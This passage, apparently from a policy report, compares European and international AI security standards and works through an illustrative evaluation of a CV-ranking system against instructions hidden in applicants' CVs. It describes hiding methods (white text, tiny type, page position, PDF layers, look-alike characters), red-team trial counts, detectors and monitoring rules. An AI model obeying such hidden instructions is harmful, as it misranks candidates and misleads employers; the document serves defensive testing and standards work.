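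Even late 2026 was too optimistic for the cybersecurity standard, which iTeh Standards lists for publication on 12 January 2027. It also lists the draft as still at the enquiry stage, so a bad result there could delay publication further. The Commission then has to cite the standard, which took about three months from adoption for EN 18286. A similar wait would give the CV ranker's provider a presumption of conformity from around April 2027, less than eight months before its duties begin in December.

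CEN and CENELEC had already tried to save time by deciding in October 2025 that a draft which does well in the enquiry can be published without the Formal Vote. The committee then deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

An enquiry exists to find mistakes, but the shortcut could allow a standard to be published without correcting them. For example, a security researcher might point out that the clause on adversarial testing overlooks instructions hidden in documents. The standard could still be published with that known omission, and after citation it would still create a presumption of compliance. If the committee did correct the text before publication, the national bodies would not vote on the corrected version. Small organisations may also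 have less influence when a process moves quickly, since they have fewer experts to send to meetings.

CEN-CENELEC answers that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders, that work on the next version begins immediately after publication, and that the measure is exceptional and temporary. It also cites the urgent demand for the standards. The answer is fairly convincing on participation. The European Trade Union Confederation's newsletter (ETUC, 2025) notes that people can comment in the enquiry even if they don't belong to a national standards body. It also describes a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, which suggests that the committee would handle at least some of them before publication.

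The answer is weaker on the quality of the text. A promise to fix an omission in the next version does little for a hospital that buys an X-ray reader tested under the current one. There is also less urgency now that the EU has given providers of systems like the CV ranker another 16 months. EN 18286 mostly concerns procedures, and a mistake in it would probably cause only inconvenience. But attackers could learn from a mistake in the cybersecurity standard which weakness many certified products share, so that standard deserves a final vote more than any other draft.

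On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, who as European Ombudswoman investigates poor administration in EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). For prEN 18282, publishing the enquiry comments with the committee's response to each would be a good start. Security researchers could then see which attacks the reviewers had raised and which of them the committee had left for later.

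## What do the ETSI, ISO and NIST documents add?

Providers can start on security before the European harmonised standards are ready by using AI security documents that other bodies have already published. ETSI's baseline standard covers AI systems from design to disposal. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, have a standard for managing AI within a company and are drafting others on attacks and testing. NIST, the American standards institute, has published a general method for managing AI risks and a classification of attacks. These documents fill several gaps in the AI Act and prEN 18282, but none shows whether a particular system can resist attack.

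### ETSI's baseline

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), usually known as EN 304 223, groups 72 provisions under 13 principles and five phases. The design phase covers staff training, design choices, threats and human oversight. Development covers assets, infrastructure, suppliers, documentation and testing. Deployment has one principle, on informing users, and maintenance has two, on updates and monitoring. End of life covers disposal. If the CV ranker's provider retires its product, the standard requires the provider to delete the relevant data and configuration details securely, which the AI Act does not expressly require.

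The standard also covers some ordinary security measures that prEN 18282 leaves to other documents. Companies must review who has access to their models, data and training systems, publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and test a plan for handling incidents. A provider that followed these provisions would have a good chance of noticing that its CV database still had the default password.

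Most of the ETSI text comes from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which has the same 13 principles and many almost identical provisions. The Code builds on guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published with international partners in November 2023. ETSI issued its version as a technical specification in April 2025, put it through three months of consultation and voting by national standards bodies, and adopted it as a European standard on 8 December.

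Writing for the British government department behind the Code, Issy Hall says in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that the standard turns principles into "clear, testable requirements". That is true of some provisions, since anyone can check whether a company has published a policy on reporting vulnerabilities. But the standard also requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks without specifying which attacks, how much effort the attacker makes or how often an attack may succeed. Two assessors could therefore test the same CV ranker against that provision and reach opposite conclusions.

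### What is binding and what is only recommended

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Several of the provisions that would connect one activity to another are only recommendations.

Threat modelling has the firmest rules. Developers and operators must analyse threats, and must do so again when they add or change a setting at any stage of the lifecycle. They must also manage the risk from functions that the system doesn't need. If the CV ranker's language model can read images but the ranker uses only text, the provider would have to manage the risk from image input. That is sensible given Microsoft's experience with instructions hidden in images. But developers and operators are only advised, not required, to cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning.

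The standard requires a security assessment of models, applications and complete systems before release. Testing only the language model, and not the page where applicants upload their files, would not meet this requirement. Operators must also test a system before they deploy it. The standard recommends independent testers but does not require them, and it does not mention red-teaming or set a pass mark.

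One recommendation on testing comes close to covering prompt injection. Developers should check that a model's outputs don't give operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system". This wording suits a chatbot better than a CV ranker, because the ranker's main user is the recruiter and its most likely attacker is an applicant, who is not clearly an operator or an end-user. The general duty to withstand attacks would still apply, but a tester who worked through the provisions one by one could overlook attacks by applicants.

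Monitoring has the weakest rules. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs is only recommended, so an employer could follow every binding provision on monitoring for a year without anyone reading the logs.

ETSI recommends new security tests after a major update, and a separate provision requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. Replacing the ranker's language model with another company's would therefore require new tests. The recommendation would at most cover a rewrite of the program that reads PDFs, even though the ranker's defence against white text may depend on that program.

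The standard doesn't require testers to start from the threat model, or providers to update the threat model with attacks found in the logs. Its explicit links are mostly between companies. A developer that can't resolve a threat must tell the operator, so that the operator can include it in its own threat model. Developers should also share their test findings and help operators prepare for changes to a model, for example by offering early access to the new version. A company that works with an outside provider must carry out due diligence and should make sure that the provider follows the standard.

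These provisions would help a small software company whose CV ranker depends on a large developer's language model. The company could ask the developer to accept EN 304 223 in the written agreement that the AI Act requires, which is easier than drafting its own demands for test reports and notice of updates. The developer could still refuse, or accept only the binding provisions and withhold its test findings.

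The standard is also useful against backdoors. ETSI acknowledges that companies are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Developers who use public data must therefore document where it came from and how they used it. They should also record the web address and the time they collected the data. These records don't prevent poisoning, but they help with investigating it. If researchers later report that someone poisoned a website in March, the developer can check whether it copied the site before or after that.

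### Legal standing and the missing assessment method

EN 304 223 is a European standard, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. But it does not appear to be a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it would not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. The European Commission's request for AI Act standards went to CEN and CENELEC, and EN 304 223 has no annex that matches its provisions to the Act's articles. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations.

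Slides by Scott Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on AI security, describe a separate ETSI report that compares the standards the Act needs with ETSI's work plan to find gaps. The standard itself refers to the Act mainly to explain how their roles correspond. Its "developers" can be providers under the Act, and its "system operators" can be deployers.

A provider may still benefit from following EN 304 223. The AI Act requires providers to take the state of the art into account, and a published European standard is reasonable evidence of it. EN 304 223 is also free to download, unlike prEN 18282, so a regulator might well ask why the CV ranker's provider had ignored it.

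Nobody can yet check compliance with EN 304 223 in a uniform way. ETSI planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to evaluate systems against the standard. The British trade association techUK reported in January 2026 that it was still in development (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, 2026). In July 2026 it was not among the four documents shown on ETSI's *TC SAI* committee page, which is weak evidence that it was still unpublished. Until it appears, one provider could claim to follow EN 304 223 after experts had attacked its system for a month, and another after spending an afternoon testing old attacks from a list.

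### Turning monitoring into an assessment

Another ETSI committee has gone further towards joining two of the activities. Its specification TS 104 008, which ETSI (2026) announced in January, describes continuous auditing-based conformity assessment. The provider translates legal requirements into measurements that software can check, collects the evidence automatically while the system runs, and receives a warning when a measurement falls outside its limits. The method covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security, and ETSI says it supports post-market monitoring under the AI Act.

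For the CV ranker, one measurement might be the attack success rate in a nightly test with 200 CVs that contain hidden instructions. The provider would learn of a harmful update the next morning instead of at the next annual review, and an assessor could look at a year of results instead of one test report.

A nightly test measures only the attacks it contains, however, so the figure stays the same if someone invents a new way to hide an instruction. The figure also varies by chance. Suppose the ranker follows 2 per cent of the hidden instructions on average, and each attempt is independent of the others. Four attacks would succeed on a typical night, but seven or more would succeed on about one night in nine. That would be enough to trigger an alarm set to go off above 3 per cent, even with nothing wrong, and staff would soon start to ignore it. Averaging several nights would reduce false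 alarms, but staff would learn of real problems later.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest calculating separate success rates for attacks that fit the application's purpose and attacks that don't. That would suit the ranker, since a rise in attacks hidden in CVs deserves a quicker response than a rise in attempts to make it write poetry.

A third specification covers the computers that AI runs on. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes TS 104 033, which requires a platform to keep customers' work separate on shared AI chips, detect attempts to extract information from a model, protect logs from alteration or deletion, and keep a verifiable record of how each model was developed and trained. If a hospital ran its X-ray reader on such a platform, someone who broke into the reader would find it harder to erase the evidence.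 But the platform's security would not show whether altered pixels can fool the model.

### The ISO and IEC documents

The ISO/IEC documents serve different purposes, and many are unfinished. In July 2026, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI had published 44 standards and had 48 in development, according to Luxembourg's standards service in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which it controls its work with AI. The organisation has to assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems, and covers topics such as auditors' competence.

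ISO/IEC 27090, still a draft in 2025, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems and how to detect and reduce them. ISO and IEC's security committee is responsible for it, whereas their AI committee wrote ISO/IEC 42001. A company that already manages its information security under the ISO/IEC 27000 family could add this guidance fairly easily.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI, which Portail Qualité lists as in development, includes work on red-teaming. It could be the most useful of the ISO/IEC documents for comparing systems, if it makes different testers' attack success rates comparable. To do that, it would have to settle, for example, which languages to test in. Srivastava and colleagues mention a Chinese set of test attacks that exposed serious weaknesses missed by tests centred on English. A CV ranker sold across Europe receives CVs in more than 20 languages, and a red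 team that works only in English could miss an instruction that the model follows in Hungarian.

ISO/IEC 42007, also in development, is guidance for people who design conformity assessment schemes for AI. It comes closest of these documents to a single scheme. But because it would help organisations design schemes rather than define one itself, two schemes based on it could still require different tests.

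Further drafts concern monitoring. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and ISO/IEC 25870 covers what an AI incident report should contain. ETSI has its own format for describing AI incidents. If some hospitals used one format and some used the other, someone would have to translate the reports before the maker of the X-ray reader could see that three hospitals had reported the same kind of image tampering.

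### NIST and the catalogues of threats

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Map" means understanding the system and its context, which includes something like threat modelling. "Measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers the response to risks, including after release. The framework therefore connects these activities in outline, and it is general enough for a company to use with almost any AI system. Security is only one of its subjects, which may help to explain the gaps that *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* found in it.

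NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is narrower and more useful to testers. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. A red team could use its terms to record what the testers knew about the ranker's defences.

References between these documents also become outdated. NIST issued a new edition of its taxonomy in March 2025, but the standard ETSI published that December still cites the 2023 edition. It also lists a 2022 draft of the risk management framework alongside the final version. These outdated references do little harm because they are only suggestions for further reading. They would matter more if the ETSI standard required companies to test against the attacks in the 2023 edition.

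Two newer NIST projects adapt its general cybersecurity guidance to AI. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of the first, a cybersecurity profile for AI. The profile applies NIST's widely used Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first of these subjects concerns the security of the AI system itself. The second project, which NIST proposed in August 2025, selects and adapts controls from its large catalogue of security controls for particular uses, such as generative AI and AI agents. A company that already uses the catalogue would know which controls to change, which is easier than adopting a separate scheme for AI.

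MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit behind ATT&CK, catalogues the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI and includes case studies. The OWASP lists, from a community of software-security specialists, rank or describe the main weaknesses of AI applications, including prompt injection in applications built on language models.

### Coverage of the four activities

The table shows what each document contributes. "Pass or fail" refers to a verdict that the document itself makes possible.

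| Document | Threat modelling | Red-teaming | Conformity assessment | Monitoring | Links results? | Pass or fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Required | Security tests required; red-teaming not named | Left to TS 104 216 | Logs required; analysis recommended | Partly, mainly between companies | No |
| ETSI TS 104 216 (in development, January 2026) | Would check it | Would check security tests | Yes, against EN 304 223 | Would check it | Depends on final text | Depends on final text |
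| ETSI TS 104 008 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, monitoring to assessment | Only on the chosen measurements |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | No | No | No | Attack detection and secure logs | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | General risk assessment | No | Of the organisation only | In general terms | Partly, through management | Yes, for the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | No | No | Rules for those who certify 42001 | No | No | No |
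| ISO/IEC 27090 (draft in 2025) | Guidance on threats | Suggests attacks to try | No | Guidance on detection | Partly | No |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series (in development) | No | Yes | Could supply evidence | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42007 (in development) | No | No | Guidance on designing schemes | No | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the scheme |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | General risk analysis | Testing in general | No | In general terms | In outline | No |
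| NIST taxonomy of attacks | Catalogue | Suggests attacks to try | No | No | Shared vocabulary | No |
| NIST cybersecurity profile for AI (draft) | General risk analysis | No specific method | No | In general terms | In outline | No |
| NIST security controls for AI (in development) | Helps choose protections | No specific method | No | Through existing controls | No | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue | Suggests attacks to try | No | Names for observed attacks | Shared vocabulary | No |
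| OWASP lists | Catalogue | Suggests attacks to try | No | No | Shared vocabulary | No |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Yes | Yes | Supplies evidence | Partly | Yes, mostly before release | Criteria, but probably no common pass mark |
| EN 18286 | Procedures | Procedures for testing | Supports it | Procedures | Procedures only | On procedures only |

Threat modelling has the best support, with several partly overlapping catalogues. A provider would have more trouble finding a published rule on how hard testers should try or on what to do with the threat model after an attack succeeds, and another catalogue would do little to fill either gap.

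### What a management-system certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 has the clearest "yes" in the last column, but it is easy to misread because the certificate is about the organisation. An auditor reads records and interviews staff to check whether the company has the required procedures and follows them, but doesn't have to attack any of the company's products.

Suppose the CV ranker's provider requires staff to test every release against a list of 50 attacks, of which no more than 5 per cent may succeed. Two attacks succeed, a manager signs the report, and the auditor recommends a certificate because the company followed its own rule. But the list may be three years old. Srivastava and colleagues cite research in which invisible characters, look-alike letters and similar tricks got past widely used protective filters in up to 100 per cent of attempts. If the list omits those tricks, an applicant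 with little technical skill might succeed every time.

Under a management system, the provider must also decide which risks it will accept and record its reasons. It may decide that a manipulated shortlist is an acceptable risk because a recruiter reads the first ten CVs anyway. The auditor can check that the right person made the decision, but the employer who buys the ranker might have decided differently.

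A company can also seek certification for only part of its business, and auditors look at samples. A firm with one certified department and twelve products may show its certificate to the buyers of all twelve, though an honest firm would explain which products the certificate covers. Auditors usually return once a year, and the ranker's language model could change several times between visits.

The certificate still makes it more likely that somebody repeats the tests, follows up the failures and keeps the records that linked evidence requires. A single successful red-team exercise does not guarantee any of this. If two AI systems that read X-rays had equally good test results, a hospital could reasonably prefer the one from a certified company, because that system's results are more likely to stay good.

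Some certifiers now offer assessments closer to the product. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that BSI, Britain's national standards body, launched schemes in October 2026 for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management. A buyer would still need to know whether an assessment of a language model's performance covered attacks as well as accuracy.

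## How would a joined evaluation work on one system?

Several published frameworks connect some of the four activities, but most are still proposals or guides. They list what a joined evaluation should contain without showing how one result leads to the next. Following a single attack through every step makes these links clearer. The CV ranker is a good example because researchers have measured how often applicants try to manipulate such software.

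### The frameworks on paper

The oldest framework, ENISA's *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), treats an AI system as one more asset on an organisation's computer network, so ordinary security is the first of its three layers. It was written before the AI Act became law. Polemi and Praça surveyed national authorities and found that few were ready to supervise AI security in 2023. They did not try the layers on a system, so their results don't show whether the layers work.

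RAND's guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* sorts security measures into 15 families and shows which apply during design, development, deployment and operation. Red-teaming and other evaluation appear at all four stages, and monitoring of the running system at the last two. RAND also ranks the measures by how much risk they could reduce, but warns that the order may differ between organisations. The guide helps providers plan when to apply each measure, but its table does not show which results staff need from the previous stage.

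The Cisco catalogue by Chang and colleagues links red-team testing to monitoring by giving attacks codes that teams can use in both. Cisco's comparison with other catalogues can't show whether using the codes made any system more secure.

*CoEvolution* (Makris, Fournaris and colleagues, 2025) describes two further parts of the EU project's planned hub: security monitoring and a "bill of materials" for AI models, which lists what went into each one. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular component, the CV ranker's provider could use the list to check whether its own model contained it. The paper's abstract describes the project's aims and reports no trial.

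Shukla and colleagues adapted their single scheme from their earlier work on ordinary IT. The scheme has separate measures for security requirements, ethical requirements, and threats and vulnerabilities, but no formula for turning them into an assurance level. Two evaluators could therefore assign different levels to the same results.

Ekeh's doctoral project at the University of Tartu, *Towards Model-driven Trustworthiness Assessment of AI Systems*, does produce a score. She builds a diagram of a system's parts from its documentation and calculates the shares of functional and security requirements that the design fulfils. She then analyses the threats, adds protections and recalculates the shares. She tried this on eight systems based on language models. All eight fulfilled less than 40 per cent of the security requirements at first and more than 60 per cent afterwards. The improvement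 is hard to interpret because the study describes no attacks on the systems, so a CV ranker could get a higher score for a filter against hidden text even if the filter didn't work.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) groups the Act's duties under eleven requirements. It matches each requirement with controls, which check how the provider works, and tests, which check how the system behaves. Each control or test applies to the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product. The paper illustrates the method with a high-risk system from the car industry. Red-teaming is on the list, but the assessor examines whether adversarial testing takes place, not how hard the testers tried.

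| Framework | What it joins | How | Trial on a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polemi and Praça | Ordinary, AI-specific and sector-specific security | Layers of existing practices | Surveyed authorities instead |
| Shukla and colleagues | Requirements, threat modelling, testing, audits, later reviews | One assurance level | None yet |
| Makris and colleagues | Risk assessment, assurance, monitoring | Shared hub and inventory of model parts | None in the abstract |
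| Ekeh | Design, threats and protections | Scores before and after protections | Eight systems, from documents |
| Buscemi and colleagues | Legal duties, controls and tests | A list of checks for each requirement | One case from the car industry |
| Chang and colleagues | Threat modelling, red-teaming, monitoring | Common codes for attacks | Compared catalogues, not systems |
| RAND | Security measures at four stages | A table of measures by stage | None reported in the guide |

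In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) developed a toolkit with staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo for recruitment systems that use another company's language model. It turns the AI Act's main requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Some of the questions link the activities, covering who might attack the system, whether the system can deal with white text in CVs, which security thresholds the provider chose, what starts a new round of risk management and how monitoring data gets back into it. The provider has to supply the answers, and studies of the toolkit in use are still to come.

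### One system and one threat

Suppose the CV ranker processes 100,000 CVs a year. It sends the text of each CV to another company's language model, which returns a score from 0 to 100, and recruiters read the ten CVs with the highest scores. The supplier updates the model every month. All numbers about this ranker are illustrative, but those credited to a named study are real.

The evaluation begins with the threat list. Entry 12 is an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, and it might look like this:

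| Part of entry 12 | Content (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An applicant who knows that employers use AI, but not how this ranker works |
| Route | An instruction hidden by its colour, tiny type, its position on the page or a layer of the PDF |
| Harm | A better candidate loses a place on the shortlist |
| Expected frequency | 100 in 100,000 CVs |
| Protections | The PDF program discards invisible text; the model receives the CV in a marked block, with an order to obey nothing inside it |
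| Depends on | The PDF program, the language model and the wording of that order |

The attacker and the four hiding methods come from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and found that about 1 per cent contained hidden text meant to influence the software. In more than 90 per cent of those CVs, the applicants had hidden extra skills or invented experience rather than instructions. Some had done so as early as 2019, before employers commonly used language models to screen CVs.

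Hidden qualifications are more common than hidden instructions and need their own entry with different tests, because telling the model to ignore instructions in a CV doesn't protect against a false claim of ten years' experience. The study also supports the frequency in entry 12. Its figures imply that roughly 40 of every 100,000 CVs in one of its two datasets, and 110 in the other, contain hidden instructions.

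### From the threat to a test plan

The red team can derive most of its plan from the table. It combines the four hiding methods with five kinds of wording, such as a direct order, a polite request and a false note from the recruiter. It tries each of the 20 combinations in 150 different CVs, for a total of 3,000 trials. The team uploads the CVs through the applicants' page because the threat includes the PDF program as well as the model.

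The CV ranker's testers also need a rule for what counts as a successful attack. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compares each manipulated CV with the same CV without the hidden text. It counts an attack as successful if the model obeyed the instruction, the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or the software's verdict improved to the most favourable one. This is better than counting how often hidden text reaches the model, because text that changes nothing does no harm. The testers could use the 10-point rule and also count any attack that moves a candidate into the top ten, since a rise of three points may be enough when candidates' scores are close. They should first score some unaltered CVs several times, because a language model may give the same CV different scores, and the testers could mistake that variation for the effect of an attack.

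The team should also switch off the protections one at a time, as Barach did with a set of 104 artificial CVs, 72 of which contained attacks. All 72 attacks succeeded without protection, 16.7 per cent succeeded with three kinds of filter, and none succeeded when the only protection was a marked block for the applicant's text.

The last result is weak evidence about real systems, because Barach used a simulated model that he had programmed to ignore instructions inside the block. He acknowledges that a real model would sometimes obey them. Even if all 72 attacks had failed against a real model, that would have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about 4 per cent of such attacks succeed. His software also can't yet read PDFs, the format in which Zhang and colleagues found their hidden text.

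The method is still useful for the CV ranker. If 8 per cent of the attacks succeed when the PDF program is off, the provider can record in entry 12 how much the ranker's security depends on that program.

### How many trials are enough?

Before the test, the provider has to choose the highest attack success rate it will accept. The threat list helps with this choice. With 100 attacks a year, a success rate of 1 in 20 would mean about five manipulated rankings a year, 1 in 100 would mean about one a year, and 1 in 1,000 would mean about one every ten years. Suppose the provider chooses 1 in 1,000.

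If the trials are independent and each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The provider wants this chance to be no more than 5 per cent when *p* is 1 in 1,000, so that a ranker at or above the limit would rarely pass. Solving (1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,994.2. The red team therefore needs 2,995 trials without a success, so the 3,000 in the plan are just enough.

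These results apply to one version of the ranker. If the provider repeats the test after each of the year's twelve updates, the numbers grow quickly. The last column assumes a person spends two minutes checking each trial.

| Success rate to rule out | Trials without a success | Trials a year | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 708 | 24 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3,588 | 120 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 35,940 | 1,198 |
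| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 359,472 | 11,982 |

Each trial needs two scores, one for the CV with the hidden text and one for the CV without it. At an assumed 1 cent per score, 35,940 trials cost about €720 a year in computing. Staff time at an assumed €50 an hour costs about €59,900, but most of that is avoidable because a program can compare the two scores and leave only unusual cases to a person. The provider would still have to pay people to write new attacks.

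A rule that allows no successes can also fail good systems. Suppose the ranker's true success rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit. It would still fail about a quarter of the tests, and would have about a 97 per cent chance of failing at least one of the twelve in a year. The provider could allow one success and run about 4,740 trials instead, if it decides this in advance. Otherwise it would be tempted to repeat a failed test until the ranker passed. A ranker exactly at the limit passes one test in 20 by luck, so the evidence must include every run.

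The 3,000 trials also give a looser upper bound on the success rate of each hiding method than on that of the mixture. Each method gets 750 trials, and 750 failures in a row only rule out a success rate above about 1 in 250. Showing that every method's rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take 11,980 trials in total.

More seriously, the formula assumes that real attacks resemble a random sample of the tested ones, but an attacker who adapts doesn't choose at random. Suppose an applicant has access to the same language model at home, and each new wording has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. The applicant has an even chance of finding one that works within 693 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance within 2,995. A patient attacker can therefore probably succeed within the number of trials that the provider finds reassuring. If the applicant then posts the successful wording online, others can copy it,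 and the success rate among real attacks could rise from almost nothing to almost 100 per cent.

The provider needs a second criterion, based on effort, because more trials with the same 20 combinations won't solve this problem. For example, two skilled testers who know how the protections work might get five days to find a wording that succeeds in more than half of the CVs. The ranker fails if they find one. Otherwise, the provider can report how much effort failed to produce such a wording, though it can't state a percentage. Adaptive attacks on published defences have often succeeded, so a provider should expect to fail this test at first.

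### How an assurance case records the threat

The provider now has a threat entry, a test plan, two criteria and some results. An assurance case arranges these into an argument in which smaller claims together support a main claim. For each claim, it should record the supporting evidence, the assumptions behind the claim and the findings that would disprove it.

Suppose that in the first run, text hidden behind a picture gets past the PDF program and 9 of the 750 trials that use the page position succeed. All the others fail. The overall rate is 0.3 per cent, three times the limit, and the rate for that hiding method is 1.2 per cent. The provider changes the program so that it compares the text with an image of the page, and the red team repeats all 3,000 trials. This time none succeed, and the two skilled testers also find nothing in their five days. The part of the case for entry 12 might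 then look like this:

| Claim | Evidence (illustrative) | Assumption | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main claim:** known ways of hiding instructions succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts | 3,000 trials without a success, after a failed first run | Real attacks resemble the tested mixture | A hidden instruction that works repeatedly |
| Text that people can't see does not reach the model | The corrected PDF program removed all hidden text in the second run | Applicants use one of the four hiding methods | Hidden text in the model's input |
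| The model usually ignores hidden instructions that do reach it | 8 per cent succeeded with the PDF program off | The supplier has not changed the model | A higher rate after an update |
| A skilled attacker needs more than five days to find a reliable attack | Report by two testers | They were as skilled as a likely attacker | A faster success by anyone |
| Staff notice most attacks in real CVs | Trial of the detector on CVs with known attacks | The detector and the PDF program have different blind spots | Attacks that both miss |

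An assessor can start anywhere in the table. Someone who doubts the main claim can trace it to the 3,000 trials and ask how the testers chose the 20 combinations. An engineer who plans to replace the PDF program can see which claims would lose their evidence. An employer who wants to buy the ranker can see that the claim covers only known hiding methods, not any invented later.

It may be wrong to assume that the detector and the PDF program fail independently. If both look for hidden text in the same way, text that gets past one will probably get past the other. Suppose the detector misses 10 per cent of attacks, and 1 attack in 1,000 succeeds. Multiplying these rates suggests that 1 attack in 10,000 succeeds unnoticed, but if the detector misses every successful attack, the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Adding a detector that works differently would therefore help more than adding a second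 copy of the same one.

An assurance case can mislead because the provider writes it and has a reason to choose claims it can support. A case about white text alone could be correct and still leave out text behind pictures. The column on what would disprove each claim helps in part, because it gives the assessor something to look for. Keeping the failed first run in the file also helps, because it shows that the red team could find a real weakness.

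### The monitoring rule

Once the ranker is in use, a detector searches every CV for hidden instructions. Suppose that it catches 90 per cent of the attacks and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the other CVs. In a year with 100,000 CVs, 100 of which carry an attack, the result is:

| | CVs | Alerts | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an attack | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Without an attack | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |
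| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 | 98,911 |

Only about one alert in twelve is real, even though the detector classifies about 99 per cent of CVs correctly. Attacks are so rare that even a small error rate among innocent applicants produces more alerts than the attacks do. Checking all 1,089 alerts at three minutes each would take about 54 hours a year, which a provider could manage. Automatically rejecting every flagged applicant would turn away 11 innocent people for each guilty one.

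Zhang and colleagues found a more extreme case in practice when they ran DataSentinel, a general-purpose detector, on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text meant to influence the software. It caught 87 of the 100, but only 0.9 per cent of its alerts were correct, so it must have flagged well over 9,000 CVs. Two other general detectors raised fewer false alarms but caught only 5 and 7 of the 100, probably because they look for explicit instructions.

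The team's own detectors did much better because they look for text that a person can't see. One applies simple rules about size, colour and visibility, then passes anything suspicious to a language model. About 86 per cent of its alerts were correct. The other compares the extracted text with an image of the page, and about 93 per cent of its alerts were correct. At the reported prices, checking 100,000 CVs would cost about $10 with the rules and $1,340 with the images. These percentages include hidden qualifications, which are far more common than hidden instructions, so a provider that cared only about instructions would see a smaller share of useful alerts.

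Requiring both detectors to agree would almost eliminate false alarms. The team checked 100 CVs that both had flagged, and all were real cases. But judging by the team's figures, requiring agreement would also discard nearly 30 per cent of the real cases that at least one detector had found. Staff could deal with the joint alerts first and check the others when they have time.

False alarms come from real applicants whose CVs contain decorative text, leftover watermarks or unusual page headers. Barach therefore recommends sending flagged CVs to a person instead of rejecting them. For the CV ranker, the monitoring rule might be:

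1. If a CV contains text that the page does not show, the ranker scores only the visible text, stores both versions and alerts a member of staff.
2. If the hidden text would have changed the shortlist, the security team hears about it within one working day.
3. If the CV uses a new hiding method or wording, the red team adds it to the tests and someone updates entry 12.
4. Every three months, the provider compares the number of real attacks with the 100 a year that it expected.

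The last step can change the acceptance level. If attacks rose from 100 to 1,000 a year, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one manipulated ranking every year instead of one every ten years. The ranker would be as resistant as before, but the provider might no longer accept that success rate.

### What should trigger a new test?

Entry 12 records what the ranker's protection depends on, so the provider can work out which changes call for new tests.

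| Change | What to repeat (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| New version of the language model | All 3,000 trials and the five days of skilled testing |
| New PDF program | All 3,000 trials |
| New hiding method in a real CV | 750 trials with that method, after any repair |
| CVs accepted in another language | Trials with instructions in that language |
| New design for the recruiters' login page | None of the tests for entry 12 |

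The language model matters most. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models (2026)* measured how often a single manipulated CV succeeded among equally good candidates. When the added text was "instructive", the success rate was 85.4 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 59.7 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. When it was "descriptive", the rates were 86.2 and 7.4 per cent. A provider that replaced GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V3.2 could therefore see descriptive attacks succeed more than eleven times as often, without changing any other software.

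Part of the retesting can be automatic. Barach's software runs its tests whenever a developer changes the code, and blocks the change unless the protections reduce the attack success rate by at least 95 per cent. That threshold is a sensible safeguard against careless changes, but it is too low for deciding whether to accept the CV ranker. If every attack succeeds without protection, a 95 per cent reduction still lets 1 in 20 through, 50 times the provider's limit.

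The provider could save money by matching the test to the size of the change. If eight of the twelve yearly updates are minor, it could run 299 trials after each of those and 2,995 after each of the other four. That makes 14,372 trials a year instead of 35,940. But the short test reliably detects only a large deterioration. If an update raised the success rate to 1 in 500, twice the limit, the ranker would still pass the short test more than half the time.

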